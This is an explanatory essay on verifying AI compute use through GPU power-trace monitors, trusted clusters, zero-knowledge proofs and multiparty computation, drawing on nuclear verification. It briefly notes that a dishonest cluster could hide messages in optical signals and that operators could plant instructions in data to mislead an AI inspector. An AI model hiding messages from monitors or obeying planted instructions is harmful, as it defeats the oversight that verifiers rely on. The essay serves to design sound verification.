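The Russian device had an open mode and a secure mode, which would also suit AI verification. Inspectors could watch a GPU monitor analyse public models in open mode, with every reading displayed, and then switch it to secure mode for the operator's confidential work. They would still need assurance that the monitor ran the same analysis in both modes.

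The choice between testing for general attributes and comparing with a template also affects secrecy. Inspectors can calibrate an attribute test with unclassified material and don't have to store any secret measurements. A classifier that detects training has the same advantage, because the verifier can develop it using only public models. A template is itself secret, however, and checking a GPU's physical signature against the one expected from its declared work requires one. Baker and colleagues suggest making this template by running the work on similar hardware. The barrier would have to protect it for as long as the monitor was in use.

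According to Yan and Glaser, distrust of the device is a serious obstacle to adopting any such system. The inspector fears a hidden feature that makes the device approve a fake, while the host fears one that leaks the design. More complicated electronics make both fears harder to dispel. A device that calculates a frequency spectrum and runs hundreds of decision trees is simpler than an AI chip, but more complicated than a circuit that compares one number with a threshold.

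A barrier can leak secrets even when it works exactly as intended. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues measured this leakage with a simplified example in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*. A genuine item contains a known amount of caesium and either cobalt or yttrium, and the host wants to keep secret which of the two it contains. The barrier counts gamma rays in one energy band and displays "valid" if the count is within an agreed range.

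They measured the leak as mutual information, the average reduction in the inspector's uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

X is the secret, Y is the barrier's answer, and H is uncertainty in bits. Whether the item is cobalt or yttrium is at most one bit of information. With a wide range, an answer of "valid" or "invalid" could reveal nearly 0.8 of that bit. With a narrow range, the answer revealed very little but was still useful evidence that the item was genuine. A second design, with a separate range for each kind of genuine item, leaked a lot at any width.

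The 0.8 bits is a worst case, which Reinhardt and colleagues found by searching over everything the inspector might already believe. If an inspector had good reason to think that a container held either a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium, the answer "valid" would also reveal the cobalt. Similarly, a verifier who knew that an operator was using one of two models, only one of which matched the reference, could identify the model from a pass. An operator should therefore judge a test by what a well-informed rival could learn from it. No one appears to have calculated this worst case for GPU traces.

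Researchers at Princeton have proposed avoiding the electronics. The host loads a set of detectors with the negative of the pattern that a genuine warhead should produce. Neutrons passing through a genuine warhead add the positive pattern and the two cancel, so the inspector sees a blank result and the secret pattern never appears. This would be difficult to do with a GPU because the current of a GPU serving a model changes with every request, whereas a warhead produces almost the same pattern every time.

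### Trusted clusters

Some questions need more than a fixed test. After an alarm, the verifier may want to compare a suspicious trace with the declared work, or rerun the work and record its power use. A trusted cluster allows this by dividing control between the verifier and the operator. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, guards and runs the computers, so it can trust the analysis, while the operator controls what information leaves the cluster.

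One proposal places the cluster inside an outer room managed by someone the operator trusts. That person would block unapproved cables and radio signals, search people for storage devices as they left, and monitor what appeared on the screens. The operator would also know which tests were planned, so it could often predict the results and question anything unexpected. A bribed guard could defeat these measures, but an operator already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

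Cankaya's design puts three small clusters inside the operator's data centre, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and no result leaves unless they agree. A dishonest cluster might still hide a message in tiny variations in the light it sends along an optical fibre. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back before it leaves. A simple glass splitter returns a copy to the sender, which can check that the operator hasn't altered the result.

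Harack and colleagues consider a single data centre that both sides have verified, possibly in a neutral country. One shared site would be easier to guard than a cluster in every data centre, but the traces would have to leave the operator's premises. Cankaya prefers to keep the traces there, even if they are encrypted.

Storing the traces is a separate problem. At 38,000 readings a second each, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 66 terabytes a day, or nearly six petabytes in 90 days. One solution, based on Cankaya's system for network records, is for each sensor to send the verifier only a hash of its trace while the operator stores the trace itself. The operator would have little to fear from holding data about its own chips. The verifier could later ask for randomly chosen traces to be analysed in the trusted cluster.

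The parties can negotiate how much information leaves the cluster. Baker and colleagues describe options ranging from a single yes or no, through a fixed allowance of information, to unlimited intermediate results. AI inspectors could follow up unexpected findings as human inspectors do, and then have their memories erased, which is impossible with humans. Cankaya describes an early example built by Hausenloy and Li. It uses Anthropic's Claude to read a GPU's telemetry, judge whether the GPU was training and how large the model was, and list the signals behind its verdict. An operator would probably want to keep that list inside the cluster, since free text can hold much more information than the verdict. Stopping an operator from planting instructions in its data to mislead the inspector would also take work.

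### Computing on hidden data

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for a shared computer. The operator could prove, for example, that it has a trace that matches a given hash and passes the agreed detector's test, without revealing the trace.

The main drawback is the time needed to create the proof. Cankaya cites a tool called ZKML, which took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove the output of a small AI model that performs 189 million operations. Calculating the frequency spectrum of a five-second trace with 38,000 readings a second takes roughly 17 million operations. At the same speed, one proof would take about five minutes, so proving every five-second window for one GPU would require more than 60 such machines. This estimate is rough because some operations are much faster to prove than others. According to a survey that Cankaya cites, specialised hardware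 should make proofs 10 to 100 times faster. The verifier could also ask for proofs of only a random sample of windows.

A proof would be much easier for a building meter's readings. Five minutes at two readings a second is only 600 numbers, and Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searches them with fewer than 20,000 comparisons. A proof might take seconds, but these are also the readings that least need protection.

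Secure multiparty computation is an alternative that lets both sides calculate a result together without showing each other their data. The sensor could split each reading into two random-looking numbers that add up to the true value, and give one to each side. If the reading was 417 watts, the operator might receive 1,250 and the verifier −833. Each side can add up its own numbers, so totals and averages take almost no extra work. Comparisons with a threshold are harder, because the two sides must exchange many encrypted messages. A decision forest consists almost entirely of comparisons, and the computers may have to evaluate every branch to avoid revealing which ones a trace follows. A forest of 500 trees with up to 255 branching points each would then need up to 127,500 comparisons per window.

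The verifier can keep its detector secret too, which would make evasion harder. But the operator would then have to agree to a calculation it couldn't inspect, with the same risk that cleverly chosen questions could expose its secrets. The operator might insist on proof that the hidden detector belonged to an approved family.

Neither method can show that the readings are genuine. A zero-knowledge proof confirms that a trace passes the test, but an invented trace can pass too. To prevent this, the sensor would have to sign each trace, or its hash, with a secret key, and the proof would have to include a check of that signature. Even then, someone who extracted the key could sign false readings, and someone who moved the probe to another GPU's cable would get valid signatures on readings from the wrong chip. Cryptography can therefore replace the trusted computer that analyses the data, but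 the verifier still needs seals, cameras and inspections to protect the sensor.
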